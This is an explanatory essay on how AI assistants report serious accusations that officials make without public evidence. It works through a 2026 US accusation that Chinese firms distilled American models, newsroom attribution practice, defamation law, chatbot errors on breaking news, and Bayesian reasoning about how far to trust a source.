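# How AI assistants should report serious accusations that officials make without showing evidence

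## What makes an official's unproven accusation hard for an assistant to report?

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly copying Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, through large-scale distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained its new model, Kimi K3, on outputs from Fable 5.

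Governments often make serious accusations without showing evidence. A minister names the country behind a cyberattack, or an agency links a charity to terrorism, and the proof either stays in a government file or does not exist. Many people now ask an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers in ordinary language, about such news. The assistant is then dealing with an allegation, a claim that someone did something wrong, made before anyone has publicly established it. An official is a person or body that speaks with the authority of a government office. That authority is a large part of the difficulty, because officials sometimes know things that nobody else can know and sometimes have strong reasons to accuse people who did nothing.

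### Three questions inside one

A good answer to "Did this company really hack the ministry?" has to address three separate questions: whether the official said it did, what public evidence supports the accusation, and whether the accusation is true.

It is usually easy to check whether an official made an accusation by looking at a post, transcript or press release, but the exact wording matters. In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), which accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". An assistant that summarises this as "US agencies say Beijing ran the campaign" misreports the accusation, because the agencies claimed only that the government likely knew about the distillation,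 not that it directed it.

Public evidence is material that people outside the government can inspect, such as a court filing, server logs or a satellite image. An assurance that evidence exists does not count, and neither does detail alone. The advisory's passages on the Chinese company DeepSeek list about a dozen American models and the skills DeepSeek supposedly took from them. The detail suggests an investigation, and there may well have been one, but the passages contain no account names, logs or sample exchanges that a reader could check.

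It is also easy to see corroboration, meaning support from an independent source, where there is none. Soon after Kratsios's post, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called the alleged copying "a heist", as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. A second official had now made the accusation, but there was no more public evidence than before. Three agencies signing one document might be stronger support if each investigated separately, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

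Most users want to know whether the accusation is true, but the answer may not be available, possibly for years. An assistant can easily make the mistake of treating the official's statement as proof, or the lack of public evidence as proof that the accusation is false.

Attribution means saying who made a claim, without vouching for it ("the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled Claude"). Endorsement means stating the claim in one's own voice, as true ("DeepSeek distilled Claude"). Attribution is enough to report that an official made an accusation, but it leaves open whether the accusation is true.

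### Four kinds of accusation

How well an assistant can assess an accusation's evidence and truth depends on what the official has alleged. An assistant can check some accusations against public records, while others rest on undisclosed information, concern motives, or contradict what is already on record.

A claim that someone has been indicted can be checked against court records. On the day in January 2026 when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote on X that Maduro and his wife faced an indictment in the Southern District of New York, according to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolas Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. An assistant that can search should look for the indictment and, once it finds it, state as fact that Maduro faces charges rather than attribute this to Bondi. It should not state that Maduro did what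 the charges describe, because an indictment doesn't establish that.

An assistant can't verify an accusation by searching harder if the evidence hasn't been disclosed. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (tokens are the word-sized pieces of text that models process) over millions of requests. The American AI companies and the government hold the records that would prove or disprove this. So the assistant should attribute the claim, describe what the government has and hasn't shown, and mention what sort of record would settle it. It should also date its answer, since the government may publish more next month. Many users will find this unsatisfying, but no one outside those companies and the government can honestly tell them more.

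An accusation about motive combines a claim about what someone did with a claim about why they did it, and the two may need different evidence. According to the advisory, the companies deliberately spread their requests across many providers to avoid detection at any single point. Logs could show that the requests were spread out, but they would be much weaker evidence of the reason, because a company might also use several providers for price or reliability. An assistant can therefore state the act as fact, if someone has established it, and still attribute the claim about purpose to the advisory. Shen reported that several AI experts called the American accusations against Moonshot "political". That is also an unproven claim about motive, made by people who were not present when officials decided to make the accusations, so an assistant should attribute it to those experts rather than repeat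 it in its own voice.

An accusation may also conflict with what is already on the record. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled several American models, including Claude Sonnet 4, to train its R1 and V3 models. The same document dates R1 to early 2025. But *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of how recent language models' knowledge is, lists Claude Sonnet 4's release date as 22 May 2025, so R1 did not learn from it. An assistant that only attributed the claim to the agencies would mislead the reader by leaving out this conflict, so the dates belong right next to the claim.

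The agencies may have meant later versions, though, since DeepSeek kept releasing new ones under the old names, including a V3.1 in August 2025. Even if the date is wrong, that doesn't show that DeepSeek distilled nothing. An assistant should say which part of the accusation fails and report the rest as still unproven.

One document, or even one sentence, can contain several kinds of accusation. For example, the agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because, they say, it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. Anyone can find the published figure in DeepSeek's technical report, but outsiders can't check the supposedly missing cost. It therefore makes more sense to assess each claim separately than to give the whole statement a single verdict.

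### Repeating as fact, and dismissing by source

The first mistake an assistant can make is to repeat the accusation as fact, usually without having decided to believe the official. The advisory opens by stating that Chinese companies "are conducting systematic extraction" from American models, and an assistant that keeps the same grammar in its summary endorses the claim unintentionally. Shortening a text can have the same effect, since "according to" is among the easiest phrases to cut. The user's wording can also lead to this mistake. Someone who asks why a company stole a rival's technology has already assumed that it did, and an assistant that explains why confirms the assumption.

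The accused bears most of the harm. A company can lose customers and a person can lose a job over a charge that later proves unfounded, and neither can reply in a private conversation they don't know about. The user is also harmed if they cancel a contract or share the claim because of the assistant's answer. If someone publishes the assistant's sentence without the attribution, later readers may mistake it for corroboration, although it comes from the same official.

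The opposite error is to dismiss the accusation because of who made it. An assistant might answer that "this government always says such things about its rivals" and never discuss the evidence. Lowering one's belief in a claim because of who made it is called ad hominem discounting, and it can be justified, because a speaker's record and interests affect how reliable their word is. It becomes an error when the assistant does it instead of checking for evidence, since even an official with a poor record may be referring to a real indictment with a docket number.

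Dismissing a true accusation harms the people the warning would have protected, such as customers whose data a firm leaked or a company whose work a rival took. These people are harder to picture than a named defendant, which may be one reason dismissal can feel like the cautious option. Dismissal also harms the user, who leaves believing that the matter is closed.

Hedging every claim equally doesn't solve the problem. "Officials allege this, while others dispute it" fairly describes a claim that rests on secret files. Using that sentence for the R1 dates would be false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence is not equal. It would also create unfounded doubt about an indictment that anyone can read.

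### What an assistant cannot do that a reporter can

A reporter can call the official's ministry to ask what an accusation is based on, ask the accused for a reply, and hold the story until someone answers. An assistant cannot contact anyone, and it has to respond within seconds or minutes using text that already exists.

Some of that text is training data, the material the model learned from, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. The rest comes from retrieval, in which the assistant searches for documents and answers from them. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) explains that most assistants do not search for every query, because searching costs money and slows the answer down. Automated routing determines which queries trigger a search, and the companies do not disclose how it works.

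The capture of Maduro showed what happens when that decision goes wrong. Within hours, WIRED asked several assistants about the news. ChatGPT, in a version with a cutoff of September 2024, responded "That didn't happen" and, as Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, blamed the user's supposed confusion on "sensational headlines" and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, gave a similar denial. Claude also began by saying it had no information about such an event as of its January 2025 cutoff, but according to WIRED, it then ran a search, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly.

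Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, treats the failure as inherent in systems that are "inevitably stuck in the past". CJR instead blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. When its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the raid, it searched and answered correctly, and the model probably hadn't been retrained in that time. Claude's result supports this explanation, since its training data was also about a year old and a search corrected its answer. Old training data made the error possible, but the error seems to have reached users because the system didn't search.

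None of these errors, including ChatGPT's denial, came from distrust of President Trump, who had announced the capture. The user could not see that, however, and CJR worries that confident errors of this kind persuade people that someone has manipulated them. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that it used less computing power on the answer. A new and startling accusation against a public figure could easily trigger the same kind of filter.

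An assistant may know about an older accusation but not how it was resolved, because the resolution came after its training cutoff. Suppose an official accused someone in the spring, the training data ends in the summer, and a court cleared the person in the autumn. The model will have learned about the accusation but not the acquittal. An assistant also can't rely on its own estimate of its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* compared the cutoffs that developers publish with the ones that models give for themselves. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave January 2025 and the model gave April 2024. For Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic gave August 2023 and the model gave 2021. An assistant's lack of any record of an event is therefore poor evidence that the event didn't happen, and a search is the only sensible next step.

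In the first hours after an accusation, nearly everything an assistant finds by searching is coverage of the accusation itself. Ten articles may all be based on one post, and an assistant that counts articles will mistake that single source for agreement among several.

An assistant also works under a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company offering it adds before the conversation, usually without showing them to the user. These instructions might require very short answers or restrict searches to certain sites. A two-sentence limit leaves little room to say who made the accusation, what evidence they showed and whether it is true. Reporters also have house rules, but they can ask an editor for an exception.

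Finally, assistants have many readers. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users for July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By November, OpenAI's Adam Fry put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion users, with search-like queries at roughly a fifth of Google's volume, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). News is a small part of this use. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people surveyed used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. But a third of those weekly news users ask chatbots to assess how reliable a news source is, which comes close to asking whether to believe an official.

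Many people who get news from chatbots see only the answer. Across 27 countries and territories, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is fewer than half of the users, and people may overstate such habits. For the others, what they think happened depends on whether the summary kept the word "alleged". A newspaper that drops the word can correct the article, and readers who come back will see the correction. An assistant writes a new answer for each person, so it can repeat the same bad phrasing in many conversations, and there is no shared page where a correction can appear.

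## How do newsrooms report an accusation that comes without proof?

Newspapers and broadcasters have long reported unproven official accusations, and many have written rules for doing so. The best known include those of the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters, two international news agencies whose stories other outlets reprint, and the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American membership body, publishes a voluntary code for anyone who reports news. In October 2026 its members approved the code's first revision in 12 years, with 93% in favour, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The revision covered fairness in reporting on allegations, among other subjects.

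### When to attribute, and to whom

In its general news values, AP asks reporters to attribute any disputable fact that the agency did not witness, gather or confirm itself. Reuters' *Standards & Values* has a rule specifically for accusations, "Allegations should not be portrayed as fact", and tells reporters not to treat a criminal charge as a sign of guilt. The BBC has long asked its staff to attribute claims and allegations that they cannot corroborate.

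Reuters says attribution lets readers judge how reliable the material is. A vague attribution such as "officials say" only partly helps them do that. Reuters prefers named sources because they are accountable for what they say. When an official will not be named, AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* calls for a description specific enough to show how the person would know, such as "a senior official in the agency directly involved", and, where relevant, the official's motive for talking. Reuters does not let its journalists write "sources" when they have only one, because the plural would make a single accusation look corroborated.

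A false accusation can spread widely even when it is carefully attributed. On 15 November 2022, AP sent out a bulletin citing an unnamed senior American intelligence official, who said that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. The missile had most likely come from Ukraine's air defences. Bauder (2022), in *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*, reports that AP fired a reporter over the error and began reviewing its rules on anonymous sources. The bulletin attributed the claim, but one unnamed official was weak support for an accusation that could have drawn NATO into a war. Reuters runs stories based on a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases and with special authorisation. An assistant searching that evening would have found many outlets repeating the bulletin, and no editor would have checked its answer before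 it reached the user.

### Verbs and headlines

Reporters usually attribute an accusation with "said" because it adds no judgment about the statement. Oxford University Press' *Verbs to avoid for attribution*, from a journalism textbook, warns that "claimed" casts doubt on a statement and that "admitted" suggests a confession. The textbook also advises against "believes" and "feels", since a reporter knows only what a source says. "The White House believes that Moonshot copied Claude" would report a state of mind that outsiders cannot check.

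Some reporters use "claimed" to signal that the speaker has offered no support. But the signal is hard to interpret, and a reporter who writes "said" for one government and "claimed" for another judges them differently without giving a reason. It is clearer to use "said" for both and state in the next sentence what evidence each has shown.

The accused's response needs the same care. Reuters tells its staff to avoid "refute", which means to disprove. A company that only denies an accusation has not refuted it. "Did not comment" is more neutral than "failed to comment", which implies that the company did something wrong by staying silent.

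"Alleged" causes a different problem, because it doesn't show who made the accusation. The AP Stylebook tells writers to name the source of an allegation and not to call an event "alleged" when everyone agrees that it happened. If a ministry's network was certainly hacked and only the culprit is in dispute, "the alleged hack" wrongly casts doubt on whether the hack happened.

Headlines leave little space for any of this, and many people read nothing else. The SPJ's previous code, SPJ (2014), asked for special care not to oversimplify when "promoting, previewing or summarizing a story". The headline on Chow's report of the Moonshot accusation avoids this in a few words by opening with the official and using the verb "accuses". Shen's headline puts "IP theft" in quotation marks and attributes the claims to the US, which also works, although quotation marks are easy to lose when someone retells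 the story.

An accusation can still do harm when it is phrased as a question. In *Incrimination through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues had people read headlines about political candidates and then rate the candidates. Asking in a headline whether a candidate had links to something disreputable left nearly as bad an impression as asserting it, and even denying the link did some harm.

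### Asking the accused for a reply

Reuters describes a duty to let the subjects of allegations give their side. SPJ's 2014 code told journalists to seek those subjects out "diligently". The BBC is also subject to a fairness code from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, under which people accused of wrongdoing should normally get a timely chance to respond. Ofcom's *Procedures for the consideration and adjudication of Fairness and/or Privacy complaints* set out how it would handle complaints about the BBC's online material.

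Reporters normally ask the accused for comment before publication, with enough detail about the accusation to allow a real answer. When an official makes an accusation on live television, many outlets publish at once, say that they have asked for comment, and add the reply when it comes. The Society of Professional Journalists' 2014 code supported this practice by telling journalists to update and correct a story throughout its life.

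A reply can also improve accuracy, because the accused may have a contract, a date or a server record that somebody can check. Readers learn little from a bare denial, since guilty and innocent companies both deny accusations. Reuters says fairness does not always require equal space, so a short denial can be reported in one line. An assistant can't request a reply, but it can search for one the accused has already published. It should not write that the accused "has not responded" just because its search found nothing.

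### Should the reporter say who is right?

Critics have long complained that these rules make it too easy to stop at quoting both sides. In a 2009 essay, Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, attacked what he called "he said, she said" journalism. He argued that such stories report a public dispute without any real attempt to assess the clashing claims, even though they could be checked, and so let the reporter avoid taking a side.

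The standard evidence that this misleads people comes from climate reporting. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled 636 articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it, although climate scientists were far from evenly divided.

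With official accusations, the bigger danger may be that the story has no second side. In May 2004 *The New York Times* acknowledged that its reporting on Iraq's supposed weapons programmes had let questionable claims stand unchallenged. Many of those claims were attributed to officials or defectors, which kept the paper from asserting them in its own voice but did not lead anyone to check them.

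Tom Rosenstiel, who advised the SPJ on its revision, offers another argument for saying more. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) quotes him as saying that the press is now "less of a gatekeeper and more of an annotator" of what people have heard elsewhere. Kratsios published his accusation against Moonshot himself, so a newspaper could not have kept it from the public by holding the story back. An assistant's user has likewise usually heard the accusation before asking about it.

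Defenders of restraint answer that reporters who judge an accusation early will sometimes get it wrong, and that readers who notice will trust them less. A good example is from February 2020, when Senator Tom Cotton suggested that the new coronavirus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan, and a *Washington Post* headline called this a conspiracy theory that was "already debunked". The paper removed both terms in 2021, explaining in a correction that nobody had determined the virus's origin in 2020 or since. It could have avoided the error without believing Cotton, by reporting that he offered no proof and that many scientists thought a natural origin more likely.

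The BBC's latest written guidelines lean towards restraint. They took effect in September 2025 and place the chapter on impartiality ahead of the one on accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. The order may change little in practice, and the BBC's standard of "due" impartiality has never required it to treat every claim as equally sound. But an editor who thinks of impartiality first may be slower to write that a minister is wrong.

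The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Rosen objects to reporters not checking claims that they could check, and nobody at the *Post* could have checked where the virus came from. When a court docket or a product's release date can settle a claim in minutes, a reporter who merely quotes both sides has failed the reader. When the proof is classified, the reporter can judge only what the official has shown. The camps do disagree about the cases in between, where the public evidence points one way without settling the matter. In those cases it seems best to describe the evidence and say which way it points, since a one-word verdict would hide how strong it is.

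### What "without evidence" can mean

Many newsrooms now add "without evidence" to an official's claim as a compromise between simply attributing it to the official and calling it false. The phrase is short and often accurate, but readers can take it to mean that the official showed no evidence, that no evidence exists, or that the evidence contradicts the claim.

A reporter can usually confirm that an official showed no evidence, but not that none exists. Chow reported that Kratsios "presented no evidence", which describes what he did in public. "There is no evidence that Moonshot copied Claude" would be a much broader claim, because it covers files that the reporter has never seen.

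At the State Department on 3 February 2022, Matt Lee of AP asked the department's spokesman, Ned Price, for evidence of the American accusation that Russia was planning to film a staged attack as a pretext for invading Ukraine. Price replied in effect that his own statement was the declassified information. A reporter could have correctly written that the United States had made the accusation without showing evidence. Russia invaded three weeks later. The invasion didn't prove that Russia had planned the film, but it bore out the broader American warning, and readers who had taken "without evidence" to mean "made up" would have been badly misled.

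The phrase "without evidence" can also be too weak. After the 2020 American election, news stories often said that Donald Trump was claiming "without evidence" that fraud had cost him victory. By the end of that year, courts had rejected dozens of lawsuits and Georgia had counted its presidential votes three times. There was so much evidence against the claim by then that "falsely" was the accurate word. Similarly, "unsupported" would be too weak for the claim that DeepSeek's R1 learned from Claude Sonnet 4, because the release dates contradict it.

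Reporters need evidence that a claim is wrong before they write "falsely", and evidence that the speaker knew it was wrong before they write "lied". A reporter who has neither can say exactly what is missing in only a few more words, as in "Kratsios did not publish any logs or account records".

### What readers believe afterwards

Experiments on readers give some support to critics of plain attribution. Raymond Pingree (2011) had people read news stories that either resolved factual disputes or left them open. Those who read the unresolved version were less confident that they could find out what is true in politics, at least if the issues interested them. Fact-checks also try to resolve factual disputes, and research mostly finds that they move people of all parties towards the truth.

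The best evidence on AI fact-checks comes from *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Chatbots* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), which reports two experiments with 705 American adults. Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They discussed each headline with a chatbot and then rated it again. The two chatbots were built on OpenAI's GPT 5.1, searched the web and began each discussion with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". One had left-leaning sources and instructions, and the other had right-leaning ones. The 412 participants in the first experiment used both chatbots, while the 293 in the second chose one.

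Trust moved in the direction of the verdict, even when the verdict was wrong. The table gives the average change in points for the first experiment, then the second.

| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, true headlines | Change in trust, false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 / −1.02 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

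When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in that headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Depending on the chatbot and the experiment, it failed to label between 9% and 20% of true headlines as true. The chatbot's politics made little difference, even to participants who could see that it leaned the other way. People discounted its verdict somewhat only when it confirmed a true headline that was far from their own views.

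The "Unverifiable" row is the most relevant to accusations that rest on secret evidence, because "unverifiable" is often the accurate verdict on them. That verdict lowered trust in three of the four cases, and in the first experiment it lowered trust in true headlines as well as false ones. Some readers apparently take "nobody can confirm this" to mean "this is probably untrue", and they might read "without evidence" the same way.

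These figures are limited because the "Unverifiable" verdicts were not assigned at random, so the headlines that received them may have been unusual in other ways. The study also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot in between, so part of the change may come from being asked again. An earlier experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite effect. People believed a false headline more when ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer about it. Those participants saw screenshots of answers from a version without web search, whereas He and colleagues let participants hold a live conversation. An assistant therefore can't count on readers to take "unverified" in any one way, and it should say outright that the lack of public proof leaves open whether the accusation is true.

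A correction may not repair the damage to the accused even when readers believe it. In experiments described in *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson gave some participants a damaging claim about a political candidate and gave others the same claim followed immediately by a correction. A control group never saw the claim. People who read the correction accepted that the claim was false, but they still rated the candidate lower than the control group did.

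Thorson describes two ways this can happen. The accusation may leave a bad feeling that a correction, being less vivid, doesn't remove. Readers may also reason that if someone accused the candidate of one thing, other accusations are more likely to be true. They did this more readily when the candidate belonged to the other party. She was somewhat encouraged to find that politicians who made false accusations also lost standing.

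Accurate wording therefore can't remove all the harm that repeating an accusation does to the accused. That harm doesn't justify withholding an accusation that a user has asked about, because the user has already heard it, but it is a good reason for an assistant not to bring up unproven accusations when someone asks for a company's address or a minister's date of birth.

### Why attribution is no complete defence in law

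In most common-law countries, a writer who says "according to the minister" can still be sued for what the minister said. Under the repetition rule, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is as liable as the person who first made it. To defend the report as true, a newspaper generally has to prove that the accusation is true, not just that the minister made it. Without this rule, anyone could avoid liability for spreading a ruinous rumour by attributing it to someone else. Reuters reminds its staff that even with a named source, "we remain liable for accuracy, balance and legal dangers".

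The most useful exception protects fair and accurate reports of official proceedings and documents, such as a trial or a published indictment. How far it covers an official's other remarks depends on the jurisdiction, and it may not cover a social media post.

Some American courts recognise a further exception called neutral reportage, which began with a dispute over the pesticide DDT. *The New York Times* reported that a publication of the National Audubon Society, a conservation group, had accused scientists who defended DDT of being paid to lie, and several of the scientists sued. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court ruled for the newspaper. The court held that when a responsible and prominent organisation makes serious charges against a public figure, the press may report them accurately and neutrally, even if the reporter doubts they are true. A reporter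 who endorses or distorts the charges loses this protection.

Those conditions leave out private individuals, who are often the people an accusation hurts most. Many American courts have declined to adopt the exception, and the Supreme Court has never endorsed it. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected it in *Norton v. Glenn* (2004), a case about a newspaper that had reported a town councillor's sexual accusations against two fellow officials. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 offers a similar protection to publishers that report a dispute of public interest accurately and impartially, even if they did not check whether each side's allegations were true.

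Courts have only begun to apply these rules to AI. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT told a journalist that a legal complaint accused him of embezzlement. The complaint was real, but it had nothing to do with Walters. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damages. The journalist had quickly realised the answer was wrong and never published it. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and a person who lost a job or a contract over an answer would have a stronger case.

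In another 2025 case, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google because an AI-written Google search summary said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. This case is closer to the problem of official accusations because the summary falsely attributed the accusation to a named official.

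## When is it fair to doubt a claim because of who made it?

Attribution tells readers who made an accusation, and many of them will use the name to decide whether to believe it. Most people who study argument now accept that it is sometimes reasonable to doubt a claim because of its source, and they disagree mainly about when. Courts, for example, reasonably let a lawyer ask whether a witness has lied under oath before. Logic textbooks have traditionally treated doubt based on the source as a mistake. They list attacking the speaker instead of answering the claim as a fallacy, called an ad hominem argument (Latin for "against the person").

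### Character, interest and inconsistency

*Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), by the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, is one of the fullest studies of the subject. Walton separated attacks on a speaker's character from those that point to a stake in the outcome or to a conflict between the speaker's words and actions. He thought any of these could be a good reason to give a claim less weight. He suggested asking whether the charge against the speaker is true and relevant, and whether the critic wants people to reject the claim outright or only to trust it less.

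A speaker's character is a fair reason to doubt a claim when it affects their honesty or competence on the subject. In February 2022, Matt Lee of AP pressed State Department spokesman Ned Price for evidence of a Russian plot and reminded him that American officials had wrongly said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. That past error was a fair reason to ask for evidence, but it couldn't show that the new warning was false. A spokesman's divorce or drinking would not have been a reason to ask for more evidence.

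Someone who benefits from a claim has a reason to make it whether or not it is true. A minister who wants tariffs on a country, for example, gains from accusing its companies of theft. Logicians often call an objection based on the speaker's interests a circumstantial ad hominem. But the people with the most to gain are often also the best informed. A company whose work a rival has copied wants the rival punished, and it also has the server logs. The speaker's interest is therefore a good reason to look for independent support and omitted facts, but it is weak evidence that the accusation is false.

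Inconsistency can mean that a speaker contradicts an earlier statement or that the speaker is a hypocrite, and people often confuse the two. If an official blames Russia for a hack in March and Iran for the same hack in May, at least one of the statements is wrong or incomplete, so the contradiction is evidence about the accusation itself. Hypocrisy is much weaker evidence. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Beijing denied the charge and pointed to America's own spying, which Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed a year earlier. America's spying was a fair subject for complaint, but it had no bearing on whether the officers had broken into the companies' networks.

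### Arguments that anyone can check

Who makes a claim matters least when readers can check it without trusting the speaker. For example, the objection that DeepSeek's R1 could not have learned from Claude Sonnet 4 rests on the two models' published release dates. Anyone can look those up, so the objection would be equally strong if DeepSeek's own lawyers had raised it.

Kratsios showed no evidence for his accusation against Moonshot, so a reader could judge it only by how plausible it was beforehand and how likely he was to be right. What he could know and what he stood to gain were therefore relevant.

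Many official accusations fall in between, as when an agency describes server logs but does not release them. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, give a similar example of a doctor who relies on a laboratory's test result. The doctor's reasoning may be excellent, but the diagnosis is less certain if the laboratory sometimes mixes up its samples. Similarly, anyone can check whether an agency's conclusion follows from the logs it describes, but they have to trust the agency that the logs exist and contain what it says.

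### How far a speaker's word should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, makes it possible to say how much trust should matter. The formula is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The prior is how probable the claim was before the official spoke. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is:

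odds afterwards = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the evidence is that the official made the accusation. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show that the likelihood ratio can include trust in the speaker. This means estimating how probable the statement would be from a reliable speaker and from an unreliable one, then weighting each probability by how likely the speaker is to be of that type.

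The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this kind in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). With probability r the source is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise the source makes the claim with probability a, regardless of whether it is true. If the accusation is true, the chance of hearing it is r + (1 − r)a, because a reliable source will make it and an unreliable one may. If it is false, only an unreliable source would make it, and the chance is (1 − r)a. Dividing one by the other gives:

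likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

Suppose a reader gives an accusation a 20% chance of being true, and an unreliable official would make it half the time whether or not it is true (a = 0.5). If the official has an even chance of being reliable, the likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. The table shows the result for other levels of trust.

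| Probability that the official is reliable (r) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% |

The last row is the most important for anyone tempted to dismiss an accusation because of its source. A reader who has no trust in the official should stay at 20%. Whatever the starting probability, the minister's statement is no reason to think the accusation less likely than before. "The minister said it, so it's probably false" is therefore a mistake if the accusation was more likely than not beforehand.

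Belief should fall below the prior only if the speaker makes such accusations more often when they are false than when they are true. For example, a government might prosecute quietly when it has real evidence and go on television mainly when it has none. If it makes a public accusation in 20% of true cases and 40% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and a prior of 20% drops to about 11%. Showing that a government behaves this way takes specific evidence. A reputation for lying isn't enough, because an official who says whatever is convenient will also make true accusations when they are useful.

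The complaint that a government "always says such things about its rivals" means that a is high, where a is the chance that an unreliable official would make the accusation whether or not it is true. Suppose the official is still as likely to be reliable as not (r = 0.5). If a is 90%, the accusation raises the reader's belief from 20% to only 35%. If a is 10%, belief rises to 73%. So it is fair to give less weight to accusations from a government that accuses everyone than to those from one that rarely accuses anybody.

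Trust also limits how far secret evidence can persuade. Hahn and colleagues calculated that belief levels off when the source is only partly reliable, however strong the evidence that the source reports. In the example with r and a both at 0.5, an official could describe the hidden proof as overwhelming and the reader should still stop at 43%. To get past that figure the official would have to publish something, or give the reader another reason for trust. (Whether a refusal to publish is itself a clue is a separate matter.)

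Nobody can measure r for a real minister, so these numbers are only illustrations, and an assistant that quoted "43%" to a user would be inventing precision. The model also treats every source as either perfectly truthful or indifferent to the truth, although real officials are often right about one subject and careless about another. An assistant can still look for evidence of how much to trust an official. Hu and Ho, in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, model a listener who has to work out a source's expertise and intentions while trying to learn the truth. Their model predicts that the listener needs some shared knowledge to start from. For official accusations, that means the parts people can check. If a ministry's dates, names and docket numbers are correct, its uncheckable statements on the same subject deserve somewhat more trust, and if they aren't, somewhat less.

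### What people do with a source they distrust

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine the source and the evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short conversations in which one person tried to convince another of a claim, such as that a new drug was safe. The speaker cited either one or fifty experiments that had found no side effects, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Both the source and the amount of evidence affected the ratings, and strong evidence from a reliable source produced higher ratings than the sum of the two effects would have, as Bayes' rule predicts, because trust in the source multiplies the effect of the evidence.

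In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates reported their own beliefs before and after reading a recommendation for an energy drink. The recommendation came from either a consumer watchdog or the same junk email address. When the recommendation relied on athletes' praise, it changed people's minds significantly more if it came from the watchdog. When it contained statistics and mentioned scientific tests, the source made no significant difference.

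With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the result should still worry anyone who reports official accusations. The statistics in the junk email were no easier to check than the athletes' praise, and readers apparently gave the email credit for details that its sender could have made up. An assistant that repeats an agency's long list of specifics may have the same effect on its users, even if every sentence begins with "the agency says".

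Other researchers, from a school called pragma-dialectics, think people treat personal attacks as a breach of the rules of discussion. They hold that an attack that breaks those rules is a fallacy and should not change anyone's belief. In experiments by Frans van Eemeren, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels, participants tended to rate such attacks as unreasonable. But people can call an attack unfair and still be influenced by it.

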